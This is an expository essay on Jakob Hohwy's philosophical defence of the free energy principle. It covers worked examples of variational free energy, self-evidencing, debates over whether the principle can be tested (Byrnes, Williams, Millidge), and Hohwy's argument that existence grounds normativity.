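# Jakob Hohwy on the free energy principle, self-supervision and normativity

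## The free energy principle and Hohwy's first defences of it, to 2019

Jakob Hohwy is a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne who writes on perception, consciousness and the theory that the brain works by predicting its sensory input. Since the early 2010s he has been one of the main philosophical defenders of the free energy principle, a very general claim about living things proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston of University College London.

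The principle is the claim that any self-organising system at nonequilibrium steady state with its environment must minimise its variational free energy. A system is at nonequilibrium steady state when it keeps returning to a limited set of states while exchanging energy and matter with its surroundings. For example, a mouse's temperature and blood sugar stay within narrow ranges for as long as it eats and breathes. Variational free energy is a statistical quantity whose formula resembles that of free energy in physics, but it measures something else. If the principle holds, it applies to bacteria as well as people. Critics have objected that it is too general to be believable and that it has too little content to matter, and Hohwy's early work tries to answer both objections.

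### From staying alive to free energy

The argument starts from the observation that fish are found in water far more often than out of it, and that an animal spending equal time in every state open to it would soon die. In *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind* (2015), Hohwy calls this observation "fairly trivial" and suggests that one could define a phenotype by the states in which one expects to find the organism. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues make the same point more formally. They write down an equation for a system whose states change under a regular flow plus random noise, and work out what follows if the long-run distribution over its states does not change. They ask what things must do given that they exist, whereas many biological theories address what things must do in order to exist.

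The surprise of a sensory input is its negative log probability under a model, so an improbable input has high surprise. Surprise in this sense is not a feeling. It depends on the model, so being surrounded by air is a high-surprise input for a fish but a low-surprise one for a person. The environment reaches an organism through its senses, which here include the sensing of temperature, posture and the inner organs. An organism that keeps to its usual states therefore has sensory input with low surprise on average over time.

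But an organism cannot directly determine how surprising its input is. It would need the true distribution of inputs for a creature of its kind, and Hohwy points out that to get this directly, it would have to average over infinitely many copies of itself in all sorts of states. Even a system that has a model cannot calculate the probability of an input exactly in a realistic world, because it would have to sum over every combination of hidden causes that might have produced the input, and there are far too many combinations.

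Free energy gets round this. The system needs a generative model, p(h, s), which is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes h and the sensory inputs s that they produce. It also needs a recognition model, q(h), its current probability distribution over the causes of its input. Then

F = KL( q(h) ‖ p(h | s) ) − ln p(s)

The first term is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far q is from the exact posterior, the distribution over causes that Bayes' rule gives once the input has arrived. The second term is the surprise. A KL divergence is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise.

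In that form the equation is no help, since the system can compute neither term. But the exact posterior equals p(h, s) divided by p(s). Write the divergence out with that substitution and a ln p(s) appears that cancels the surprise, leaving

F = Σ q(h) [ ln q(h) − ln p(h, s) ]

Everything on the right-hand side now comes from the system's own two models. The remaining sum is an average under q, which can be a simple distribution that makes the average easy to compute. A system that lowers F either brings q closer to the exact posterior or lowers the surprise itself.

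### A worked example

Suppose an animal stands at the far end of a field, and the prior probabilities are 0.8 that it is a dog and 0.2 that it is a sheep. The input is a woolly outline, which has probability 0.1 given a dog and 0.9 given a sheep. The joint probabilities are 0.08 for dog-and-woolly and 0.18 for sheep-and-woolly. They add up to 0.26, so the surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The exact posterior probability of a dog is 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.31.

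| q(dog) | Divergence from exact posterior | Surprise | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (the prior) | 0.52 | 1.35 | 1.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 0.31 (the exact posterior) | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The columns add up, within rounding error. The first value of F comes from the second formula: 0.8 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.08) + 0.2 × (ln 0.2 − ln 0.18) = 1.86. This calculation doesn't use the exact posterior, yet a system that kept shifting q in whichever direction lowered F would still bring q to 0.31. On Friston's and Hohwy's account, perception is this process.

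Perception has now tightened the bound until F equals the surprise, so it can't lower F any further. The remaining 1.35 nats are there because a woolly outline was improbable under the model. Only a different input can lower F, and getting one takes action. A non-woolly outline has probability 0.74 and a surprise of 0.30 nats. Active inference means choosing actions by inferring which will best keep the system in the states it expects. Hohwy's later work applies it to whole plans of future action.

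F also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far q has moved from the prior, and accuracy is the average log probability of the input under q. When q equals the prior, complexity is zero and the whole 1.86 is inaccuracy. When q equals the exact posterior, complexity is 0.57 and inaccuracy is 0.78. Hohwy uses this form to bring in action. With q fixed, F can fall only if the organism samples input that fits q better.

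The example has only two possible causes, so it is easy to add 0.08 and 0.18 directly. It therefore shows how the arithmetic works but not why it is needed. The example also takes the generative model as given. If the 0.8 were badly wrong, the system would still minimise F, but with the wrong numbers. Showing that the inputs a model makes probable are the ones that keep a creature alive requires a further argument.

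### The Predictive Mind

Hohwy came to the free energy principle from work on delusions, and then from a group in Aarhus that began deciphering Friston's framework in the early 2000s. His first book on the subject, *The Predictive Mind* (Hohwy 2013), argues that all the brain does is minimise prediction error, the gap between the input its model predicts and the input that arrives. If the distributions involved are bell-shaped, minimising free energy amounts to minimising prediction errors, each weighted by its precision, or reliability. Hohwy saw no fundamental difference between the two formal frameworks, but he appealed to free energy only "obliquely" in the book because the language of hypothesis testing better suited his questions about perception.

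He opens by comparing the brain in its skull to a person shut in a windowless house who hears a tapping sound. The sound might come from a woodpecker, a branch, a burglar at the lock or a machine that neuroscientists built to make exactly this noise. The machine would explain the sound perfectly, but it is a bad guess because it was so improbable beforehand. To guess well, the person must weigh how well each explanation fits the sound (its likelihood) against its prior probability, as Bayes' rule requires.

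In that chapter, Hohwy raises an objection that is important to his later arguments. He considers explaining perception by brute bias, on which brains just happen to settle on "bicycle" when they get a certain input. He objects that this describes only how the system behaves, and leaves out how it ought to behave to perceive the world correctly. Adding prior beliefs does not solve the problem by itself, because if those beliefs came from earlier perception, the explanation is circular. Hohwy wanted an account in which both inference and prior beliefs could be judged against a standard, without help from outside the brain. In 2013 he looked for that standard in probability theory.

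The philosopher Wanja Wiese (2014), in *Review of The Predictive Mind*, raised a related problem. Hohwy distinguished perception from action by direction of fit: perception changes the model to suit the input, and action changes the input to suit the model. Wiese asked what gives a particular brain state one direction and not the other. If a state has action's direction of fit only when it directly causes movement, then only low-level error signals about the position of the body have it. If indirect causing counts, nearly every brain state has both directions at once, and it is often unclear whether a mismatch with the world is a mistaken belief or a goal the agent has not yet reached. The difference bears directly on Hohwy's objection to brute bias, since only a mistaken belief calls for a change of mind. Two years after the book, Hohwy wrote that the free energy principle posits no fundamental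 difference between perception and action, which come about mainly as different directions of fit, but this does not answer Wiese's question.

### Self-evidencing

The idea of self-evidencing, which ties Hohwy's later defence together, comes from his paper *The self-evidencing brain* (online 2014, print 2016). In it he assumes that the prediction-error theory is true and works out its consequences. He borrows the term "self-evidencing" from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who in 1965 applied it to explanations whose only available support includes the event they explain.

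Hohwy adapts an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a burglar is the best explanation for a footprint in the snow outside a window, and the footprint is the evidence for the burglar. This circle is harmless because the burglar explains why the footprint is there, while the footprint makes the burglar more probable. The burglar isn't needed to establish that there is a footprint, since anyone at the window can see it. The circle becomes vicious only when someone doubts the footprint itself, for example by suggesting that hoaxers faked it. Citing the burglar doesn't answer that doubt, which requires independent evidence.

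The reasoning about footprints extends easily to brains. Statisticians call the probability of an input under a model the evidence for that model. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lowering surprise is the same as raising the evidence for one's model. In the example of the dog and the sheep in the field, the woolly outline gives the model evidence of 0.26, and a non-woolly one would have given it 0.74. People can also act to seek evidence for a model. For example, someone who already suspects a burglar can walk to the window and look for prints.

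Hohwy then treats the input that a brain explains away as evidence for the brain's own existence. He quotes Friston, who holds that an agent which minimises surprise gathers as much evidence as it can that it exists, provided that the agent itself counts as a model of its surroundings. The proviso matters because a model can predict badly and still exist, as a weather model does after a wrong forecast. Someone who thinks that organisms *have* models, but are not themselves models, can accept everything up to this point and conclude only that good predictors collect evidence for what they predict. Hohwy identifies the agent with the model, and in *The self-evidencing agent* (2026), his second book on these themes, he makes this part of the definition: self-evidencing occurs when a model exists because it serves to explain observations, which thereby become evidence for it.

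One can check a single piece of evidence, such as a footprint, against other evidence, but nobody can check the whole of their sensory input against anything else, because they have no other access to the world. So a boundary separates the brain's evidence and model from the causes it can only infer. Hohwy openly accepts that this lets in Descartes' sceptic, who asks how we know that an evil scientist is not feeding us our experiences. The philosopher Andy Clark, who defends much the same theory of the brain, had argued that inference is what gives creatures a tight grip on the world. Hohwy answers that faster processing and more levels of it do not remove the boundary, just as collecting rainfall samples and averaging them does not turn them into the rain itself.

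Yet in the same paper he describes such a system as "supervised directly by the truth", since prediction error is feedback from the world. The two claims are compatible because the feedback comes from outside but without labels, and the system has to work out for itself which of its beliefs to change. His later notion of self-supervision developed from this idea.

### Too ambitious or too trivial

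By 2015 Hohwy was defending the free energy principle under its own name, against the charge that it is preposterous. In *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind*, he first compares the brain with the heart. The heart behaves differently in sleep and in a sprint, and depends on intricate flows of ions through its cells, but nobody thinks this refutes the claim that it pumps blood. Similarly, facts about how neurons fire do not count against the claim that the brain minimises free energy, because the firing may be how it does so.

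Hohwy's defence relies most on a comparison with evolution by natural selection, which he dropped in 2020. He thinks that limiting the principle to, say, visual illusions and not action misunderstands what sort of theory it is. If someone proved that evolution could not account for the eight eyes of most spiders, people would start to doubt the whole theory rather than accept it for everything else. He supports this with a case of "explaining away". When the lights go out in your house, you suspect a possum on the power line. Then you see the neighbours checking their fuse boxes, and the possum becomes much less likely, although a possum and a general blackout could both have happened. Similarly, he argues, it would be too great a coincidence for something as basic as an organism's ability to stay in its usual states to have two independent explanations. He concludes that the principle applies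 everywhere or is false, and that its breadth alone is no objection, because evolution is just as broad and is true.

This answers people who reject the principle only for its ambition, but it gives no positive reason to accept it. Hohwy said that the principle had far less evidence behind it than evolution has. Because the claim is all-or-nothing, a single exception would also threaten the whole principle. He allowed, for instance, that some structures deep in the brain might have evolved independently of free energy minimisation, and he called for evidence on the point.

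The opposite charge is that the free energy principle is trivial, because a theorist can invent prior probabilities after the fact that make any belief come out as good Bayesian inference. Hohwy again points to evolution, about which people also tell just-so stories. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran once published a hoax explanation of why gentlemen prefer blondes, and some readers reportedly took it seriously. Such stories don't discredit evolutionary theory, because there is also detailed evidence for it. Hohwy argues that theorists can avoid triviality by using only priors for which there is independent evidence, such as the expectations that light comes from above, that objects move fairly slowly and that other people are looking at us.

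Hohwy also answered the philosophers Ned Block and Susanna Siegel, who had argued that the predictive theory gets attention wrong. When people attend to a faint striped pattern without moving their eyes, its contrast looks stronger. Block and Siegel said that, on the predictive theory, the brain should treat the extra contrast as an error and cancel it. Hohwy replied that they had left out precision. He took attention to be the expectation that a signal will be reliable. This expectation increases the weight on the error from the pattern, and the brain then accounts for the larger error by inferring a pattern with stronger contrast. He conceded that the psychologist Marisa Carrasco's existing theory explained more of the evidence specific to attention, but argued that the free energy account covers more kinds of evidence and leads to new questions. For example, it implies that people move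 by withdrawing attention from the sensation that their limbs are still, an idea that had already prompted new experiments on why we cannot tickle ourselves. Hohwy admitted that it is hard to say which theory leads to more new questions, but he judged the free energy account better overall because it unifies more, has better-motivated tools and can absorb parts of Carrasco's theory.

A more popular objection is that the principle is plainly false. If organisms minimise surprise, why don't they all find a dark, silent room and stay there? Hohwy's Brains Blog post *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind* gives this as the first objection people raise. He answers that the principle concerns the long run: a dark room lowers surprise for an evening, and then hunger sets in. This is convincing for any creature whose model gives high probability to being fed, but it depends on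 which states the creature expects, and the mathematics alone does not specify those.

Finally, Hohwy described two findings that would prove the principle wrong. The first concerns the signals that run from higher to lower levels of the brain. If they did not carry expectations about precision, that "would falsify the free energy principle" wholesale. The second would be a creature that persisted without doing anything to keep itself within a limited set of states. Hohwy granted that this is hardly a practical test, since we might not call such a thing alive; a rock persists without doing anything. Friston had suggested restricting the principle to things that actively move around among their usual states, which excludes the rock. Only the first test could be run in a laboratory, and it concerns how brains happen to be wired. Whether something could persist without acting to do so is close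 to being settled by definition.

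## The 2020 answer to the charge that the principle cannot be tested

By the late 2010s, researchers agreed little on what sort of claim the free energy principle was. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, noted that people had called it a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. The label matters because a natural law needs evidence and a theorem does not. Hohwy (2020), in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*, treats the principle as a theorem. He accepts that no experiment could refute it, and argues that it needs no experimental support because it consists of conceptual analysis and mathematics.

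### An analysis of existence

The argument starts by defining existence, for a self-organising system, as continually revisiting the same states or their close neighbours. The states the system tends to visit define its model, so existing entails keeping surprise low. In a changing environment, a system that did nothing would drift into surprising states and disintegrate, so it also has to act. The mathematics then provides a quantity, the free energy bound, that a finite system can minimise in place of surprise.

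None of these steps is an observation of an animal or a brain. Hohwy therefore distinguishes the "must" in the principle from the "must" of a natural law, if laws are generalisations from observed regularities. He compares the reasoning to Kant's inquiry into the conditions that make perception possible, and takes the free energy principle to answer the same question about existence.

### The comparison with Hamilton's principle

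Hohwy's precedent for an untestable principle that scientists respect comes from physics. Hamilton's principle concerns the action, which is a mechanical system's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over time:

S = ∫ (T − V) dt

When one person throws a ball to another, we can imagine many paths that start and end at the same places and times, each with its own value of S. On the path the ball actually takes, S is stationary, meaning that a very slight change to the path barely changes S. Physicists can work out the ball's motion from this condition once they know the forces on the ball. Hohwy holds that an object that failed to conform would not falsify Hamilton's principle, and that the free energy principle likewise stands whether or not particular systems conform to it. Yet Hamilton's principle is central to physics, so being a priori cannot by itself make a principle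 irrelevant to science.

In his footnotes, Hohwy limits the analogy with Hamilton's principle. He does not claim complete parity, since Hamilton's principle may owe nothing to conceptual analysis. Some philosophers of physics have argued that it is the most fundamental law of nature, and therefore empirical. Hohwy thinks that the free energy principle applies to systems for which Hamilton's principle holds, and he grants that if Hamilton's principle is not a priori, then arguably the free energy principle isn't either. He also notes that a projectile does not in any sense compute the stationary points of its action.

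The analogy with least action shows that an untestable principle can be valuable, but not that the free energy principle is. Beren Millidge, who has worked on the mathematics of the free energy principle, illustrates this in *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) with an invented "Principle of Prime Action", which states that every particle moves so that its action is a prime number. Nobody could falsify this either, because one can construct a formula that makes the action prime for any observed path. Least action is still the better principle because its formulas tend to be simple and it has led physicists to results they would have struggled to find without it. Millidge thought it too early to say whether the free energy principle had produced advances outside its own literature.

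### What could count against the principle

Hohwy thinks the principle is open to criticism even though it is a priori. Critics could show that he has analysed existence badly, and he allows that there may be other concepts of biological existence. They could also find a mistake in the mathematics or in how it applies to this concept of existence.

Two months before Hohwy's paper appeared, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai posted *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020). They proved by counterexample that the original "free energy lemma", the step that lets one describe a system's internal states as inferring external ones, is wrong when taken at face value. They also showed that different papers had used inequivalent definitions of the Markov blanket, the set of boundary states that separates a system statistically from its surroundings. They said these problems did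 not conclusively rule out the general ideas. Friston's group acknowledged in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) that his 2019 monograph on the principle contained at least one technical error. So the principle is open to the kind of refutation that Hohwy allows, and the version people defend today partly repairs the original.

Another question is whether anything satisfies the principle's conditions. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) points out that no organism is ever in a true nonequilibrium steady state, since all of them age and die. X-rays and gravity act on neurons without first passing through the senses, which violates the Markov blanket condition. Millidge thinks it might be enough to satisfy the conditions approximately, just as treating a planet as a single point hardly affects its calculated orbit.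 But he said in 2020 that nobody knew how well the results hold under small violations. An experiment therefore couldn't refute the principle, but it could show that the principle doesn't apply to us.

### Dropping the comparison with evolution

In 2015, under the heading *A preposterous principle?*, Hohwy wrote that we must decide whether to believe the free energy principle on the evidence, as we did with evolution. By 2020 he thought the comparison misleading. Critics sometimes dismiss evolutionary theory as the platitude that the fit are those that reproduce, and the comparison invites them to dismiss the free energy principle in the same way. He had also come to see the two as different kinds of theory. Evolutionary theory sketches a causal mechanism and would be false if biologists had found no natural selection in actual organisms, whereas no such finding could undermine the free energy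 principle.

In 2015 Hohwy proposed a laboratory test of whether descending signals in the brain carry expectations about precision. On the 2020 view, a negative result would count against predictive coding but not against the principle. However, if results can't count against the principle, they can't support it either, so Hohwy can no longer cite the findings about illusions, movement and decisions that he could count in its favour in 2015.

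### From the principle to predictive coding

Experiments test process theories, accounts of how a particular kind of system minimises free energy. Hohwy's main example is predictive coding, the theory that the brain reduces its precision-weighted prediction errors. Deriving predictive coding from the principle requires several additional assumptions.

The mean-field assumption comes first. A brain has to estimate many hidden causes at once, such as the distance of a fence and the brightness of the daylight. A complete recognition model would include how each estimate depends on all the others. The mean-field assumption replaces it with a product of separate distributions, q(h₁, h₂) = q(h₁) q(h₂), which takes much less computation. Hohwy quotes Friston and the neuroscientist Klaas Stephan, who suggested that brains evolved to exploit this simplification. This is an empirical claim and could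 be false.

Next comes the Laplace assumption, that each distribution is Gaussian, with a single peak. The brain then only has to keep track of a best estimate, μ, and its precision. In the simplest case, with one cause, one input s and fixed precisions,

F = ½ πₛ (s − μ)² + ½ πₚ (μ − m)² + constant

where m is the prior expectation and πₛ and πₚ are the precisions of the input and the prior. Suppose an animal expects a fence to be 10 metres away, with precision 0.25, and its eyes indicate 16 metres, with precision 1. Leaving out the constant, F is 18 if the animal sticks to 10 metres. It reaches its minimum of 3.6 at 14.8 metres, where the two weighted errors balance: 1 × 1.2 on one side and 0.25 × 4.8 on the other. Minimising free energy has become minimising prediction error.

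This assumption can fail too. If the true distribution has two peaks, an input close to one can register as a large error relative to the other. Friston argued in 2009 that there was no evidence of brains encoding two peaks at once. He pointed to ambiguous figures, where perception switches between two readings without holding both.

The equation still has no terms for neurons, so to test it researchers need assumptions about anatomy and timing: that the cortex is a hierarchy, that predictions travel down it and weighted errors travel up, and that precision corresponds to how strongly the receiving neurons respond. Only then can they use recordings from a brain to show that predictive coding is wrong about it.

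If a prediction drawn from predictive coding were wrong, Hohwy would blame predictive coding and the assumptions behind it, and keep the free energy principle. He says that the principle does not logically entail any process theory. If it entailed predictive coding, evidence against predictive coding would also be evidence against the principle, which would then be an empirical hypothesis. Hohwy calls the principle regulatory, meaning that it guides the choice of process theories. But he admits that people had devised versions of predictive coding before the free energy principle existed, so he has to explain what its guidance adds.

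### A useful tautology or a useless one

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, thinks the principle is worth very little. Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and studies the brain's algorithms, accepts that the human cortex makes predictions and learns from its errors, but he objects to the principle as a grand theory of the whole brain. He calls it an unfalsifiable tautology and concludes that he never has to think about it, since anything that follows from it also follows directly from its premises.

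Byrnes thinks some tautologies are useful. Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from each symmetry in the laws of physics, is also a tautology. It implies that a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps its angular momentum, and proving that from scratch is no easier than proving the whole theorem first. But Byrnes says he has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that wasn't easier to discuss without the free energy principle. His example is a thermostat, which in the language of active inference "predicts" a constant temperature while the heater makes the prediction come true. He asks what happens if the heater can switch on only once an hour. He bets that people who think of the thermostat as a feedback system will answer easily, while those who think of it as making predictions will struggle.

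Friston and colleagues concede much of this. They call the principle "(almost) tautological" and say that in itself it is probably not a useful description, just as the principle of least action doesn't tell anyone how to throw a ball. They say it is useful for building simulations, where a researcher who commits to a specific generative model of an animal has committed to a falsifiable theory. They also suggest, crediting Millidge, that Noether's theorem may be a better analogy than Hamilton's principle. So the two sides agree that the principle is untestable but disagree about what it is good for. The thermostat bet rests on Byrnes's experience as an engineer and concerns convenience, which varies from person to person. It doesn't bear on Hohwy's main reason for adopting the principle, which is that it explains how a system can make mistakes by its own standards.

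### Williams's dilemma

The philosopher Daniel Williams (2021) makes a more damaging argument in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?* Supporters say that the principle holds for every self-organising system and that it has important implications for how the brain works. Williams argues that no single reading of the principle supports both claims.

On what Hohwy calls the descriptive reading, one can describe any persisting system *as if* it minimises free energy. He finds it plausible that this is necessarily true, because each step of the derivation just redescribes the system's persistence. But it leaves open how the system persists. Biologists similarly describe organisms as if they try to maximise their fitness, without supposing that anything inside them calculates it.

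On the explanatory reading, systems persist because their mechanisms actually carry out the computation, adjusting probabilistic models to lower free energy. This would tell neuroscientists a lot about the brain, but it isn't a necessary truth, and Williams thinks it is false of some systems that we understand completely. One is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed steady although no part of it performs Bayesian inference. When the engine speeds up, weighted arms on a spindle swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and let in more steam.

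The derivation seems to explain *how* systems persist, since it describes them as minimising free energy because they can't evaluate surprise. Williams answers that the need to minimise surprise comes from our decision to describe the system using probabilities, and isn't necessarily a problem for the system itself. Hohwy had made much the same point about projectiles.

Hohwy replies to the point about the governor in a footnote, where he distinguishes self-organising systems from mechanisms with a fixed repertoire, whose designer has done the inference for them. If this distinction excludes the governor, it does so by limiting the principle to systems that infer their own courses of action. Whether the brain is such a system is then an empirical question that the a priori argument can't settle.

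A reviewer of Williams's paper argued in another defence that good explanations can be largely a priori. Fisher's principle, for example, uses game theory to explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females, without relying on the details of any particular species. Williams replies that Fisher's argument still depends on a contingent fact, that selection favours reproductive strategies that contribute to fitness. The argument for the free energy principle is supposed to hold for every possible system that persists, so it can't depend on such facts.

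Williams thinks Hohwy's appeal to extra assumptions doesn't help either. Hohwy never said that the principle yields predictive coding on its own, but Williams is asking whether it gives any reason to prefer theories in which the brain minimises free energy in some form. Predictive coding relies on the mean-field assumption, which concerns how the brain's recognition model divides up, and the Laplace assumption, which concerns the model's shape. Both presuppose that the brain has a recognition model, and on the descriptive reading the principle gives no reason to think so. Neuroscientists would have to find evidence for one, and once they had, the principle would add nothing. Williams doesn't object to the models that Friston's framework has inspired, only to the claim that first principles support them.

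I think Williams is right about this, and Hohwy's own paper illustrates the problem.

He suggests there that a purely bottom-up theory of perception, in which the brain decodes the sensory signal without comparing it to a model, would probably not conform to the principle. But if every self-organising system that persists must minimise free energy, a bottom-up perceiver that stayed alive would minimise it too. The principle can count against the bottom-up theory only on the explanatory reading, and the a priori argument doesn't establish that reading.

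### The high road and the low road

Friston has called the route from first principles the "high road" to predictive processing, the family of theories that say the brain works by prediction. The "low road" builds the case from evidence, one phenomenon at a time. In 2019 he wrote that the high road shows that predictive processing is a necessary consequence of existing.

Friston's more recent position is closer to Williams's descriptive reading. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, a comment on the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff's 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, he says that "as if" means a mathematical equivalence open to several interpretations. Kirchhoff had argued that generative models can explain the brain only by idealising it, like the physicist in the joke whose solution works only for spherical cows. Friston answers that the description can be exact at a suitable scale. An astronomer can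 describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, although anyone landing there needs to know about the craters. Kirchhoff restates his view in *Response to Karl Friston*. Even if Friston is right about exactness, this doesn't answer Williams, because a description can be exact at one scale and uninformative about the mechanisms at a finer one.

In the introduction to his 2026 book, Hohwy takes the high road "somewhat unapologetically". He describes self-evidencing as a method for understanding things that exist, and allows that whether the principle applies to a system can depend on how one describes it. He adds that it would make no sense to say that some organisms evolved self-evidencing and others did not. Evidence bears on the process theories, and he finds the signs there promising, "though the empirical jury is still out". In an endnote,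 he cites Williams as a critic of the distinction between principles and process theories, and he leaves systematic replies to journal articles.

This concedes Williams's point about mechanisms. If the principle is a method of description, and only evidence can show whether a brain works as predictive coding implies, then the high road cannot show how the brain works. Yet Hohwy also writes that the high road motivates predictive processing directly from an understanding of existence, which Williams denies, and the introduction contains no new argument against him. It does repeat the reason from 2020 for preferring theories that conform to the principle, which is that they describe agents that can learn and act without an outside supervisor. That reason does not require the principle to reveal any mechanism, but it does require that minimising free energy give a system standards of its own.

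## The 2020 argument that existence brings norms with it

Hohwy argues that the free energy principle gives a system standards of its own. He starts from Friston's 2010 remark that a system cannot tell whether its input is surprising, and that being able to tell would not be enough to avoid surprising input. The second claim can simply mean that the system must also act on what it knows, but Hohwy thinks there is a deeper problem. Surprise depends on a model, so a system that avoids surprising input must in some sense know its own model, and it is hard to see how it could.

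Labelled examples from a programmer would not explain how the system knows what to expect, because the labels reach it as more sensations, which it would again have to assess for surprise. The programmer must also understand the labels already, so appealing to them explains the system's understanding only by assuming someone else's.

The alternative is to wire the model in, so that it is just one of the causes of the system's behaviour. Suppose such a system has always responded to dogs with an internal state we call "dog", and one day it responds to a sheep in the same way. We want to call this a mistake, but the state may have meant "dog or sheep" all along, in which case the response was correct. The system's past behaviour fits both readings, and so does a complete description of its wiring, because the wiring determines only what the system *would* do. Hohwy holds that nothing is a model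 unless there is also something the system *should* do, and can fail to do. By normativity he means this difference between what a system would do and what it should do.

Philosophers call the dog-or-sheep puzzle the disjunction problem, and it arises for bodily regulation as well as for concepts. If a body usually keeps its heart rate near some level and then lets it race, the body may have broken its own policy or followed one that always allowed for racing.

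### Rules, and behaviour that is always optimal

Hohwy traces the problem to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that a rule can't by itself determine what to do, since one can always interpret it to fit whatever one did. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke developed this into a general scepticism about meaning. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant a function that agrees with addition for smaller numbers and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have answered 5, and nothing in your past sums rules this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* draws the lesson that, without a principle connecting the underlying facts to meanings, one can pair the two "in any old way".

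Hohwy finds the same problem in statistics, in what is known as the complete class theorem. As he states it, for any loss function (a measure of how bad each outcome is), some set of priors makes a system's behaviour optimal by Bayesian standards, and for any priors, some loss function does. To see how the two trade off, imagine a rabbit that does best to run from dogs and ignore sheep. It minimises its expected loss by running whenever

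prior odds × likelihood ratio × cost ratio > 1

The prior odds are the probability of a dog divided by that of a sheep. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the current input given a dog, divided by its probability given a sheep. The cost ratio is the cost of ignoring a dog divided by the cost of running from a sheep. A rabbit with prior odds of 4 and a cost ratio of 3 runs on exactly the same occasions as one with prior odds of 1 and a cost ratio of 12, so an observer couldn't tell whether a rabbit thinks dogs are common or assigns a high cost to ignoring them.

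Hohwy's version is stronger than the standard theorem, which covers a decision rule only if no other rule does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all the others. If the rabbit did something worse than both running and staying, whatever was in the field, no prior would make that optimal. But an observer who can also choose the loss function can always find a prior and a loss function that together make the action optimal.

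Active inference removes the ambiguity by treating losses as priors, so that the outcomes an agent prefers are the ones it expects. This makes the problem of normativity worse, because if the rabbit one day ignores a dog, the natural explanation is that its priors have changed and that its decision was optimal given the new priors.

### From existing to being right

Hohwy's solution has four steps:

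1. A self-organising system exists by keeping to unsurprising states, which it does by minimising free energy.
2. Minimising free energy brings its recognition model, q, closer to the exact posterior over the long run.
3. Bayes' rule is a norm. It prescribes how much weight to give to prior belief and how much to new evidence, and a system that gets the balance wrong infers badly.
4. So what the system would do, described purely as cause and effect, approximates what it should do.

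The mathematics matters most at the second step. The system can approach the exact posterior just by changing q, so it doesn't have to understand the standard beforehand, and nobody has to supply one. Hohwy thinks it doesn't have to calculate with probabilities either. He uses "approximate inference" to mean that the system's states come to resemble the states it would be in if it were calculating the exact answer. A system could do this through ordinary causal processes.

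If systems that exist always did what they should, they could never make mistakes, and the problem would return. Hohwy answers that free energy has to fall only on average over time. A system starts with poor settings for q, and its free energy can rise while it tries others. So even if its causal make-up would eventually lead it to infer "dog" only for dogs, it can still infer "dog" when it meets a sheep. That inference is wrong because it differs from what exact inference would have given. Hohwy says only that the period for the average must suit the organism.

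Hohwy argues that following the rule "minimise free energy" is the same thing as existing. This is his reply to the objection that the rule is as open to reinterpretation as any other. He describes his solution as reducing both the "would" and the "should" to the "is" of existence. Wittgenstein wrote that when he runs out of justifications for how he follows a rule, he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." For Hohwy, what one does at that point is exist, by sampling a limited set of unsurprising states.

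This reply stops the regress, but it can't also explain mistakes. (This objection is not from the published debate.) A system that follows the basic rule for as long as it exists can't break that rule and survive, so its everyday mistakes have to be departures from the exact posterior on particular occasions. A sceptic can then ask whether that posterior is over dogs and sheep or over some odder pair of categories.

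### The rival explanation from biology

Teleosemantics, the best-known biological approach to the problem, grounds content in function. On Ruth Millikan's version, a state means "dog" if the mechanism producing it was selected because it responded to dogs. Responding to a sheep is then a malfunction, much as a heart malfunctions when it fails to pump. In *Grounding Normativity in Biology*, Pelland defends Millikan's use of this idea against Kripke. Critics had said that biological purposes can't account for a rule such as addition, which requires explicit representations. Pelland answers that people can build the intention to add from simpler inborn capacities, such as the sense of approximate number.

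Hohwy distinguishes his view from teleosemantics in two ways. He takes teleosemantics to imply that systems minimise surprise to reach a goal already known, such as survival, whereas he wants systems to infer their own goals. He also rejects accounts on which some systems have evolved a capacity to minimise surprise. Such accounts imply that a self-organising system could exist without minimising surprise, which his analysis of existence rules out.

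The first contrast isn't fair to Millikan, whose theory doesn't require the organism to know any goal. Hohwy and the philosopher Alex Kiefer had described teleological theories more accurately in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (Kiefer and Hohwy 2017), where they say that such theories appeal to the history of learning or selection that produced a representation. That history is a fact outside the system's present workings that can favour "dog" over "dog or sheep", and Hohwy's four steps include no such fact. The drawback of teleosemantics is that a creature with no such history would have no contentful states, however well it coped.

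### The pragmatic argument

Hohwy argues that anyone who thinks self-supervision must be explained has good reason to adopt the free energy principle as a regulatory principle. He doesn't claim to have proved that the principle is true. If a process theory conforms to it, the systems the theory describes can be right or wrong by their own standards, but whether this holds for theories that don't conform remains an open question. Theories that rely on supervised learning don't conform, because the supervisor gives the system something to optimise besides free energy.

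Hohwy compares this with how philosophical analyses guide experiments. Compatibilists hold that a free action is one that follows from the agent's own beliefs and desires, even if those have causes. A neuroscientist who accepts this has a reason not to design experiments around the idea that free actions must be uncaused. On this view, Benjamin Libet's studies of brain activity before voluntary movements may have little to do with free will.

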